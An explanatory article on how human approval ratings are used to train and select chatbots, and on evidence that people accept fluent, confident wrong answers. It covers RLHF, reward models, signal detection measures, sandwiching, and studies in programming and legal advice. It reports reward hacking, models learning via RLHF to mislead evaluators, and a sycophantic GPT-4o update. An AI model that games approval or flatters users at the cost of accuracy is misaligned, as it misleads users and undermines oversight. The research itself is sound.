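# User preference for fluent, confident AI answers that are wrong

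## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected and used

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The companies that build them ask people to rate the answers. They use the ratings to train new models and to decide which model to release, so it matters what a favourable rating measures.

A tenant might ask a chatbot how long her landlord may keep her deposit after she moves out. The chatbot replies in three tidy paragraphs, giving a limit of 30 days, citing a section of the housing code and offering to draft a letter. Suppose the limit where she lives is actually 21 days and the cited section covers something else. She has no lawyer and is unlikely to read the statute herself. The answer looks like something a competent person would write, so she clicks the thumbs-up, then waits nine days longer than she needs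 to before complaining.

Her click is a form of *approval*, which here means any favourable human judgment of an answer, such as a vote, a thumbs-up, a high rating or a verdict of "correct". It records *perceived quality*, which is how good the answer seemed to her when she rated it. Nobody in the story has measured the answer's *verified quality*, which is how good it proves to be against a reliable standard, such as tests, experts with time to check, or later outcomes.

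### Where the ratings come from

Some raters are paid. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings both to train the model and to evaluate it. The company screened applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, but neither helps much in catching factual errors such as a misquoted statute. The contractors also had to guess what the user had wanted, since they were mostly judging other people's prompts. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Pairs of training contractors agreed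 with each other about 73% of the time.

Ordinary users give the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost the company almost nothing, and they come from the person who had the question. There could be a great many of them, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025). Companies can use the ratings to measure how well a model is doing, or use them directly in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses in an account of an update that made the model flatter its users.

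Public leaderboards collect votes from their visitors. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. Developers of both open and proprietary models have used these votes to compare their systems. Researchers can also train models on the votes, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did in one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Hiding the names keeps a famous brand from influencing the vote, but it doesn't help the visitor check whether an answer is correct.

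The last source is the A/B test, in which a company gives a candidate model to a small share of its users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These measure users' approval of a whole model and help decide which model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, although some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

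### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for training on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The InstructGPT work is old for the field, but it describes the procedure clearly.

Ouyang and colleagues took a model already trained to predict text and fine-tuned it on answers that the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the answers to each prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts.

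People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer a model writes during training. So the next step was to build a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. To connect these numbers with human choices, the researchers treated the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

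P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model gives the tenant's polished answer a score of 2 and a plainer, correct answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose the polished answer. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the polished answer scores 2 points higher.

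Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that people made. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). If the contractor preferred the polished answer, the penalty for the scores above is small, about 0.31. If the reward model had reversed the two scores, the penalty would be about 1.31, and the training step would raise the polished answer's score and lower the plain one's. An answer's accuracy affects this calculation only if it influenced the contractor's choice. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. The researchers shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

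The reward model also predicts the contractors' choices imperfectly. In a check that split the contractors into groups, it correctly predicted the choices of people whose data it had trained on about 72% of the time, and the choices of people whose data it had never seen about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about as often, so the model had little room to improve.

Then comes the optimisation. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the language model slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over many prompts. The quantity the algorithm tries to raise is, in its main part,

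score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

where "at the start" refers to the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly the second term counts. If the model has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer loses 2.3β from its score. Ouyang and colleagues added this brake because a model that chases the reward model's score too hard starts to exploit its mistakes. The brake limits how far the model drifts. It cannot tell drift towards accuracy from drift towards polish.

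Each round also ends as soon as the answer is scored. The tenant's extra nine days come later, so the calculation would not include them.

Approval and accuracy can improve together under this procedure. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. By 2025 OpenAI was combining several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so how much approval shapes a model depends on the weight it is given.

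### Reward hacking, calibration and abstention

*Reward hacking* means raising the score used in training without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues list some older cases. A program learning a boat-racing game collected points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. A summarising model learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but its summaries were barely readable.

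Those failures are easy to spot, since anyone who looks at the boat can see that it isn't racing. For language models, Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time judges it correct, and what score the training process gives it. A model may exploit flaws that only the automatic score has, in which case people will notice the bad answers and reject them. The problem is more serious if the automatic score has the same weaknesses as the evaluators. Answers that exploit the score would then tend to convince the evaluators too, and the usual safeguard of having a person look would stop working.

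A user's ability to protect herself also depends on the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model labels a thousand claims "80% sure" and about 800 are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If it sounds certain about all thousand and only 600 are true, it is overconfident. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is often wrong can still be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Calibration is also measured across many answers, but the tenant sees one confident paragraph, and a single thumbs-up cannot record whether that confidence was typical or justified.

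*Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and in one version they told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The InstructGPT models then tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, more so than GPT-3 did. The test scores truthfulness both alone and together with informativeness, because a model could avoid all falsehoods by always abstaining, without being useful.

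### Which answers a user can check

Economists have studied buyers in the tenant's position for decades. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the older classification with everyday purchases. Clothes are search goods, because a buyer can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good, because a buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased. A patient who feels fine afterwards cannot tell whether it was.

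Researchers have since used the term "credence good" in two slightly different senses. In the first, described in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), the customer can judge whether a service was sufficient but not whether all of it was necessary. In the second, quality remains hard to judge after purchase, as with tuna that may or may not come from dolphin-friendly fishing. Wrong AI answers mostly fit the second sense. A tenant who asks an AI a legal question can check the answer against the law, but only by doing the work she hoped to avoid.

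Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that customers who can make the diagnosis themselves may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Similarly, a housing lawyer would have seen immediately that the thirty days was wrong.

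Some AI answers are unlike credence goods because users can check them. A user can redo a sum on a calculator or put a solution back into the equation. Running a piece of code will show whether it crashes, but only on the inputs she tried, and a security hole or a failure on unusual data may go unnoticed for years. Dulleck and colleagues list software as a typical credence good, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in a strange city. Legal and medical advice are much closer to credence goods, as are summaries of long documents the user has not read. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes a product's price, interface and speed, which users can observe, from its reliability and the consequences of its errors, which often remain hard to observe even after use.

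The comparison fails in one respect. Economists' models of credence goods usually assume that the seller, like the mechanic who knows the engine is fine, knows what the customer needs and may choose to cheat. A chatbot's developer may not know that the deposit answer is wrong, and the tenant can be misled without anyone intending to deceive her. But like the mechanic's customer, she has to decide how much to trust something she cannot inspect.

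### The argument

Put together, the way people rate answers and the way developers use the ratings suggest a worry, which rests on five premises.

1. Users often cannot verify the answers they receive. Checking takes knowledge, time or money, and a shortage of these is commonly why they asked.
2. Users who cannot verify an answer rely on surface cues, such as its length, its layout, its citations and how sure it sounds.
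3. A model can produce those cues without being accurate. The tenant's answer would read just as well with any other number in place of thirty.
4. Training and selection on approval strengthen whatever earns approval. A reward model learns the features that raters favoured, whatever they were, and an A/B test promotes the model that users liked.
5. Accuracy is not always the cheapest way to earn approval. "Cheapest" refers to how much a model has to change for a given gain in score. Learning the deposit rules of every jurisdiction is hard, and learning to write three tidy paragraphs is comparatively easy.

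If all five hold, approval can rise while accuracy does not.

The premises imply only that approval can rise without accuracy. A model can still improve on both, as InstructGPT did, and the last premise would be much weaker wherever raters catch errors often enough that accurate answers earn higher ratings. A gain in approval without a gain in accuracy is also not always bad. If a new model gives the same facts in clearer prose, users are right to prefer it. The clearer prose becomes a problem when it also makes people more willing to accept wrong answers.

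## How studies separate perceived quality from verified quality

To find out whether better prose makes people accept wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many preference studies record which of two answers people like better, but not whether either answer is correct.

If visitors to a leaderboard compare models A and B on 100 questions and choose A 70 times, a researcher cannot tell from the votes alone why they preferred A. A may have been right more often, or both models may have been right every time, with A's answers better written.

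Knowing each model's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the visitors preferred wrong answers. Suppose A is right on 50 of the questions and B on 60, so that the visitors clearly favoured the less accurate model. They may still never have chosen a wrong answer over a right one. Both models could have been right on the same 50 questions and wrong on another 40, with only B right on the last ten. The visitors could then have voted for B on all ten and given A its 70 votes on the other 90. To rule this out, a researcher needs a *reference label* for every answer, meaning the trusted verdict on whether that answer is correct.

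### Four measures and an example

Once each answer has a reference label and a rater's verdict, researchers can calculate four measures. The *approval rate* is the share of all answers that raters accept as correct. *Correctness* is the share of all answers that are correct according to the labels. *Evaluation error* is the share of verdicts that disagree with the label, in either direction. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.

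Take a model that gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, both before and after a round of training on approval.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 20 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72% |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Evaluation error | 30% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

The 30% evaluation error comes from the 20 wrong answers that raters accepted and the 10 right answers that they rejected. A company that tracked only approval would see a 12-point gain and might well announce a better model, even though the model is right as often as before and all 12 newly accepted answers are wrong.

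The false positive rate can also be misleading. Suppose raters accept 20 of 50 wrong answers, a rate of 40%. If training then corrects 20 of the 30 answers they rejected, raters still accept 20 of the remaining 30, and the rate rises to 67% although no answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues guard against this by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

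### Sensitivity and the criterion

Raters may accept more wrong answers because they find it harder to tell right from wrong, or because they have become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how likely it is to be correct, which varies along a single scale. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones. The rater accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold, the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impression of right answers and the average impression of wrong ones, in standard deviations:

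d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Before training, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is about 1.10. After training, z(0.64) is 0.358 and d′ falls to 0.48. A rater who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have a d′ of zero.

The usual measure of the criterion is c, its distance from the midpoint between the two averages:

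c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A negative c means that raters lean towards accepting answers. In the example, c falls from −0.29 to −0.60, but the raters may not have become more lenient. They accept the same 40 right answers as before, so their threshold may have stayed the same while the wrong answers became more impressive by 0.61 standard deviations. That raises the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers by about 0.31, and c falls by the same amount because it measures the threshold relative to that midpoint.

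If raters instead became more lenient while judging the same answers as before training, they would accept about 46 right answers by the time they accepted 32 wrong ones. Their false positive rate would be 64%, the same as after training, but their d′ would be about 1.05, almost unchanged from before training. A researcher who reports only the false positive rate therefore cannot tell whether the errors became more convincing or the raters became more lenient.

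A d′ of 0.48 is also still positive. If people vote for whichever answer seems more correct, the same assumptions predict that, given one right and one wrong answer, they choose the right one about 78% of the time before training and about 63% afterwards. Training has made these raters easier to fool, but they would prefer wrong answers only if d′ fell below zero.

The right remedy depends on whether raters are too lenient or poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lenient raters need a reason to be strict, such as a warning or a penalty for accepting errors. A warning would help little with the trained model's answers. Raters strict enough to accept only 20 of its wrong answers would accept only about 30 of its right ones, and evaluation error would fall from 42% to around 40%. Those raters need a way to detect the errors, such as more time, a source they can open, a test they can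 run or a specialist to ask. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the remedies in use would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

Research on misinformation shows how easily people confuse perceived quality with verified quality. In the browser game Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which looked like success. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis in which all but two of the experiments showed players becoming more suspicious of headlines in general, but no better at telling true from false.

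One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, who saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. The second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in either discrimination or response bias. Their sample was smaller and recruited differently, so this doesn't prove that the choice of headlines caused the earlier gain, but it makes that gain hard to rely on. A notice that made the tenant doubt every legal answer she reads would have the same drawback as the game, because she would accept fewer wrong deadlines but also ignore more of the right ones.

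Motivation may matter as well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when researchers ask them to judge it. It therefore suggests strengthening people's incentives to use the skills they have. That advice fits headlines better than it fits the tenant, who already has a strong incentive to get her deposit back but doesn't know the statute.

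The calculations of d′ above assume that raters' impressions of right and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, d′ can change when only the raters' strictness has changed. Researchers can't check this assumption with yes-or-no verdicts, but they can with graded ratings. With a scale from 1 to 7, they can calculate the shares of right and wrong answers accepted at every possible cut-off and plot one against the other. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Seabrooke and colleagues used this measure in place of d′.

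### What each design can establish

The simplest choice is whether raters know who wrote an answer. In a blind study they don't, so any difference in ratings must come from the text. In a labelled study they see a source, and researchers can measure the effect of the name alone by putting the same text under two different names, such as a lawyer's and a chatbot's. Medical answers suit both designs, since physicians and chatbots can reply to the same questions. Blinding fails if raters recognise a chatbot by its style, such as its tidy bullet points. Neither design shows whether raters approve of errors unless someone has also checked the answers for errors.

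A researcher can avoid the labelling problem by planting the errors. For example, she can take a correct answer about deposits and change only "21 days" to "30 days", so she already knows which version is wrong. If she also writes a plain and a polished version of each answer, she can measure how much polish increases acceptance of the same mistake. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of style. It shows that people can be fooled, but not whether ordinary training produces answers that fool them. To study that, Wen and colleagues examined errors that arose without anyone instructing a model to mislead.

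Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in unintended ways. In the first evaluation of Bad News, the researchers wrote the fake headlines themselves and took the true ones from widely reported stories. Many participants would already have known those stories, so they could do well on the test by remembering the news.

Time limits can also separate perceived quality from verified quality. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and took their reference labels from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit. Because the raters could, in principle, have found the answer in the text, this design measures what people miss when they hurry. It is a good model of someone giving a quick thumbs-up to the summary of a long report. It is a weaker model of the tenant's situation, because she has time to reread her answer but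 rereading it won't tell her what the law is.

Raters who don't care will miss errors that they could have caught, so some researchers pay bonuses for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. If raters still miss errors, indifference becomes a less likely explanation. But payments can also encourage raters to overstate their confidence. For judging programs, the same researchers paid $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was incorrect, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming full confidence but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

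#### Sandwiching

In the designs described so far, raters judge an answer without being able to question the model. In practice, users can ask follow-up questions, and a good method of questioning might make up for some missing expertise. *Sandwiching*, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests this. It is named for using a task on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written on the subject. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and experts then check whether they have.

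Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Two groups of five contractors could chat with a model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions that often required specialist knowledge, and the other had questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. The contractors also answered a separate 100 questions without the model.

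On the exam questions, people alone and the model alone both scored 57%, and people using the model scored 75%. On the stories, people alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and people using the model 77%. More elaborate prompting raised the model's own scores to about 66% and 67%, still well below the scores of people using it. Published estimates put experts, or readers with unlimited time, at 90% or more. Some contractors learned to check the model's answers by asking it about each answer choice separately as a true-or-false question, or by asking for a quotation that they could look up in the story.

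The experiment also shows why the final check is necessary. On the exam questions, the contractors' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Bowman and colleagues also pooled the contractors' verdicts. Of the pooled exam answers with 99% confidence, the maximum possible, 81% were correct. Some contractors had accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to challenge them.

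The study's simplifications limit what we can conclude from it. Answer keys replaced the experts. The contractors learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a model on an unsolved problem would. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best performer in each group, because those two beat the model without its help and the design calls for participants who are less capable than the model. The decision was reasonable, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a more open-ended job, in which people without programming skills tell a model in plain language what software they want. The paper defines success as closing the gap between the results that non-experts and experts get from the model.

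#### Outcomes and decisions

A researcher could also ask the tenant to rate her answer when she reads it and again after the dispute is over. If her rating drops, some of her first approval rested on things that didn't hold up in the dispute. Researchers have tried training models on such hindsight ratings. But outcomes are a noisy measure of an answer's quality. A wrong deadline looks harmless if the landlord pays on day 15, and a tenant with sound advice can still lose in front of a bad-tempered judge.

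None of these designs measures what people do with an answer. A randomised trial can. It compares two versions of a chatbot, as an A/B test does, but records people's decisions instead of their ratings. A trial with tenants might record the day they complained or the money they recovered. Researchers assign the versions at random, so with enough participants they can attribute a difference in decisions to the chatbot. Such trials are slow and expensive, and it would be wrong to give people false legal advice about their actual deposits. Researchers therefore often have to use invented cases, where a bad decision doesn't harm the participant.

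### Threats to validity

Reference labels also contain errors. If the labels in the worked example are wrong for a random tenth of the right answers and a random tenth of the wrong ones, the 50 answers labelled "wrong" include five that are actually right, and raters accept four of those. The measured false positive rate before training becomes 44% instead of 40%, so the raters look slightly worse than they are. Errors that aren't random do more damage. If the experts who write the labels like polish as much as the raters do, they will mark some polished mistakes as correct, and the study will understate the effect it is trying to measure.

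Small samples are the most common problem. With 50 wrong answers, each judged once and independently, the rise from 20 to 32 accepted has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 43 percentage points. With ten wrong answers and the same percentages, the interval would include zero. Each participant often judges even fewer items. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* gave each participant two false news items, so individual scores on them could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A score of 0 or 100% also makes d′ infinite unless the researcher applies a correction. Asking ten contractors more questions doesn't increase the number of people in the sample.

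Models change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. Bowman and colleagues used a 2022 model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the models that Wen and colleagues trained had only seven billion. Current systems make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but people may not catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain, since the obvious ones may well disappear first.

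The choice of questions matters at least as much. Researchers pick hard questions because they need enough wrong answers to study. In the worked example after training, 32 of the 72 accepted answers are wrong, or 44%. If the model were right 95 times out of 100 and raters accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, only about 4% of accepted answers would be wrong. The false positive rate would still be 64%, because it measures how likely a user is to accept an answer that is wrong. To estimate how often she will accept wrong answers, she also needs to know the model's accuracy on the kind of questions she asks.

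Forced choices also distort results because a rater who must pick between two wrong answers will vote for one whatever she thinks of it. Outside the experiment, she could ignore both, rephrase the question or ask someone else. Forced choices do remove the effect of a rater's general readiness to say "correct", because she can't accept both answers. This makes them useful for measuring how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when a pair contains one of each, but they are a poor way to estimate how many errors people would accept.

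Finally, preferring an answer, believing it and acting on it are different things. The tenant may prefer the friendlier of two answers while doubting both. She may believe the 30-day limit but never complain because she is moving abroad, or half believe it and act on it anyway because she doesn't mind waiting. A leaderboard vote records preference, while a verdict of "correct" comes closer to recording belief. But even that verdict is somewhat artificial, because asking raters whether an answer is right reminds them that it might be wrong, a reminder that people using a chatbot at home don't get.

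## Wrong chatbot answers beside human answers in programming and law

Programming is a good subject for testing whether people prefer wrong answers, because people can check code by running it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time, although people often cite the study as evidence that programmers prefer wrong ChatGPT answers. The study does have worrying results, but they are narrower than that claim and concern a chatbot from 2023.

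### The errors in ChatGPT's answers

The researchers chose 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of the site, some popular and some obscure, some older than ChatGPT and some newer. They pasted each one into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply. Two of them checked the replies sentence by sentence against the human answer the asker had accepted, documentation and tutorials. The labelling took about 216 hours.

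They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained even one false statement or misused technical term. The most common errors were conceptual, which usually meant that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When asked how to use "public" and "private" in C++, for example, it explained the benefits of a related idea. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which tend to show up as soon as someone tries to run the program. Most were faulty logic or calls to functions that didn't exist or didn't do what ChatGPT claimed.

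ChatGPT's answers contained errors for 58% of obscure questions and 45% of popular ones. The researchers also judged 77% of all the answers verbose because they included repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary background.

Kabir and colleagues gave 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong to its successor, GPT-4, which answered six correctly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 52% figure isn't an estimate of how often a current model makes mistakes.

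### What the programmers preferred

For the user study, the researchers drew eight of the 517 questions at random. ChatGPT had answered five of them wrongly and three correctly. The 12 participants, 11 students and one software engineer, all had at least three years' programming experience. They saw a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each question, in random order and identical formatting, without being told which was which. Each participant had 20 minutes and completed about five questions, giving 56 pairs of ratings on five-point scales.

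| Average rating out of 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The difference in comprehensiveness was not statistically significant. The other three were, and all of them favoured the human answers.

The programmers failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers, even though the researchers had asked them to check. They could run code and search the web, with only Stack Overflow and ChatGPT barred, and all 12 tested code from at least one answer. But they had about four minutes for each pair of answers, and some errors would have taken longer to find. The 39% is a false positive rate, and the paper doesn't report how often the programmers rejected correct answers, so they may simply have been lenient.

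Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. This is easy to misread as the share of wrong ChatGPT answers that they preferred, which was lower. They chose ChatGPT about 20 times, and about 15 of those answers were wrong. If they covered the eight questions evenly, about 35 of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, so they preferred the wrong answer in about 43% of those pairs and the human answer in most of them.

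The 77% also depends on the choice of questions. Since ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight, someone who ignored correctness would pick a wrong answer in about 62% of their ChatGPT choices. At that rate, 15 or more of 20 choices would be wrong by chance about 18% of the time. This assumes the 20 choices were independent, but a few people made several each. The result gives no sign that correctness attracted the programmers to ChatGPT's answers, but it is too weak to show that errors did.

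In interviews afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Six mentioned language style, of whom four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. Seven said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and its solutions were thorough and easy to read. These explanations are self-reported, so they suggest a cause but don't test it. Experiments that vary length and style directly are better evidence.

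Six participants blamed a lack of expertise. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between missed errors and each participant's familiarity with the topic. We would expect one if expertise protects people, as was assumed in the earlier example of the housing lawyer. However, the participants rated their own familiarity, and a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

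The comparison was also only partly blind, because the programmers correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time. Some of them may have marked answers down for sounding like a chatbot. The researchers graded only ChatGPT's answers and not the accepted Stack Overflow answers, and "accepted" means only that the person who asked was satisfied. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators who saw only the text picked the site's accepted answer as the best about two-thirds of the time. Some of the human answers that the programmers preferred to ChatGPT's may therefore have contained errors too.

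### Legal advice from a chatbot and from lawyers

Most people can't test legal advice before they use it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied how willing people in the UK were to act on such advice. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on an online forum. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a lawyer who specialised in the area each answered every case. Every participant read all 18 cases, nine with GPT-4o's advice and nine with a lawyer's. For each case, participants rated from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on the advice.

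In the first experiment, 50 people rated advice on a nine-point scale without knowing who had written it. GPT-4o's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' averaged 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. The preference for GPT-4o is therefore fairly consistent, but it amounts to between a quarter and half a point.

Another 50 people in the first experiment knew the source of each answer. Their average ratings were 7.42 for GPT-4o and 7.30 for the lawyers, and the difference was not significant. Most of the change from the group that didn't know the source came from higher ratings for the lawyers, perhaps because people felt they should trust a lawyer. The evidence that the label affected the ratings is weak, since the test only just reached significance. Still, this group is closer to ordinary life, because a tenant who asks a chatbot about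 her deposit knows where the answer comes from.

Schneiders and colleagues state that they did not check whether the advice was accurate, because they were studying people's willingness to act. Their results therefore can't show that anyone preferred wrong advice to right advice. GPT-4o may have been correct in most of the cases, and lawyers can make mistakes too.

The published examples suggest that checking would have mattered. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and told the homeowner to build a plain timber one. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the legal height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, although special rules may apply to listed buildings, national parks and conservation areas.

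It is also unclear why people rated GPT-4o more highly. Its answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so greater length can't explain the preference. GPT-4o's answers were also harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers also hedged more. One told a tenant facing eviction over a dog that she could argue that her landlord's spoken promise had changed the lease, but warned that this was "a hard argument to make". With only three lawyers, the gap in ratings could partly reflect how those three write, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix that.

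In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or a language model had written each piece of advice. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, only a little better than chance. The programmers were right 81% of the time, but they could compare two answers to the same question, and several noticed errors they thought no human would make.

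### Following wrong advice without a human alternative

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, knew which of the chatbot's answers were wrong because they had arranged for it to give them. They used puzzles with an answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

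In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its correct answers 93% of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

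The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without help. Those working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points, to 31.5%, on puzzles where the chatbot would give a wrong answer if asked. But participants asked only 53% of the time. If the chatbot made no difference when they didn't ask, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points when they did. By the same calculation, a correct answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points.

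Access to the chatbot also increased people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the answers it was set up to give were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show what people answered but not how much they thought about it, so someone who worked on a puzzle, arrived at ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

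Their later experiments show that how often people follow the chatbot's advice can change. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among participants without payment or feedback. Because the same participants got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show whether they rejected more wrong advice because they cared more about accuracy or because they found out that the chatbot made mistakes. Most chatbot users don't get immediate feedback.

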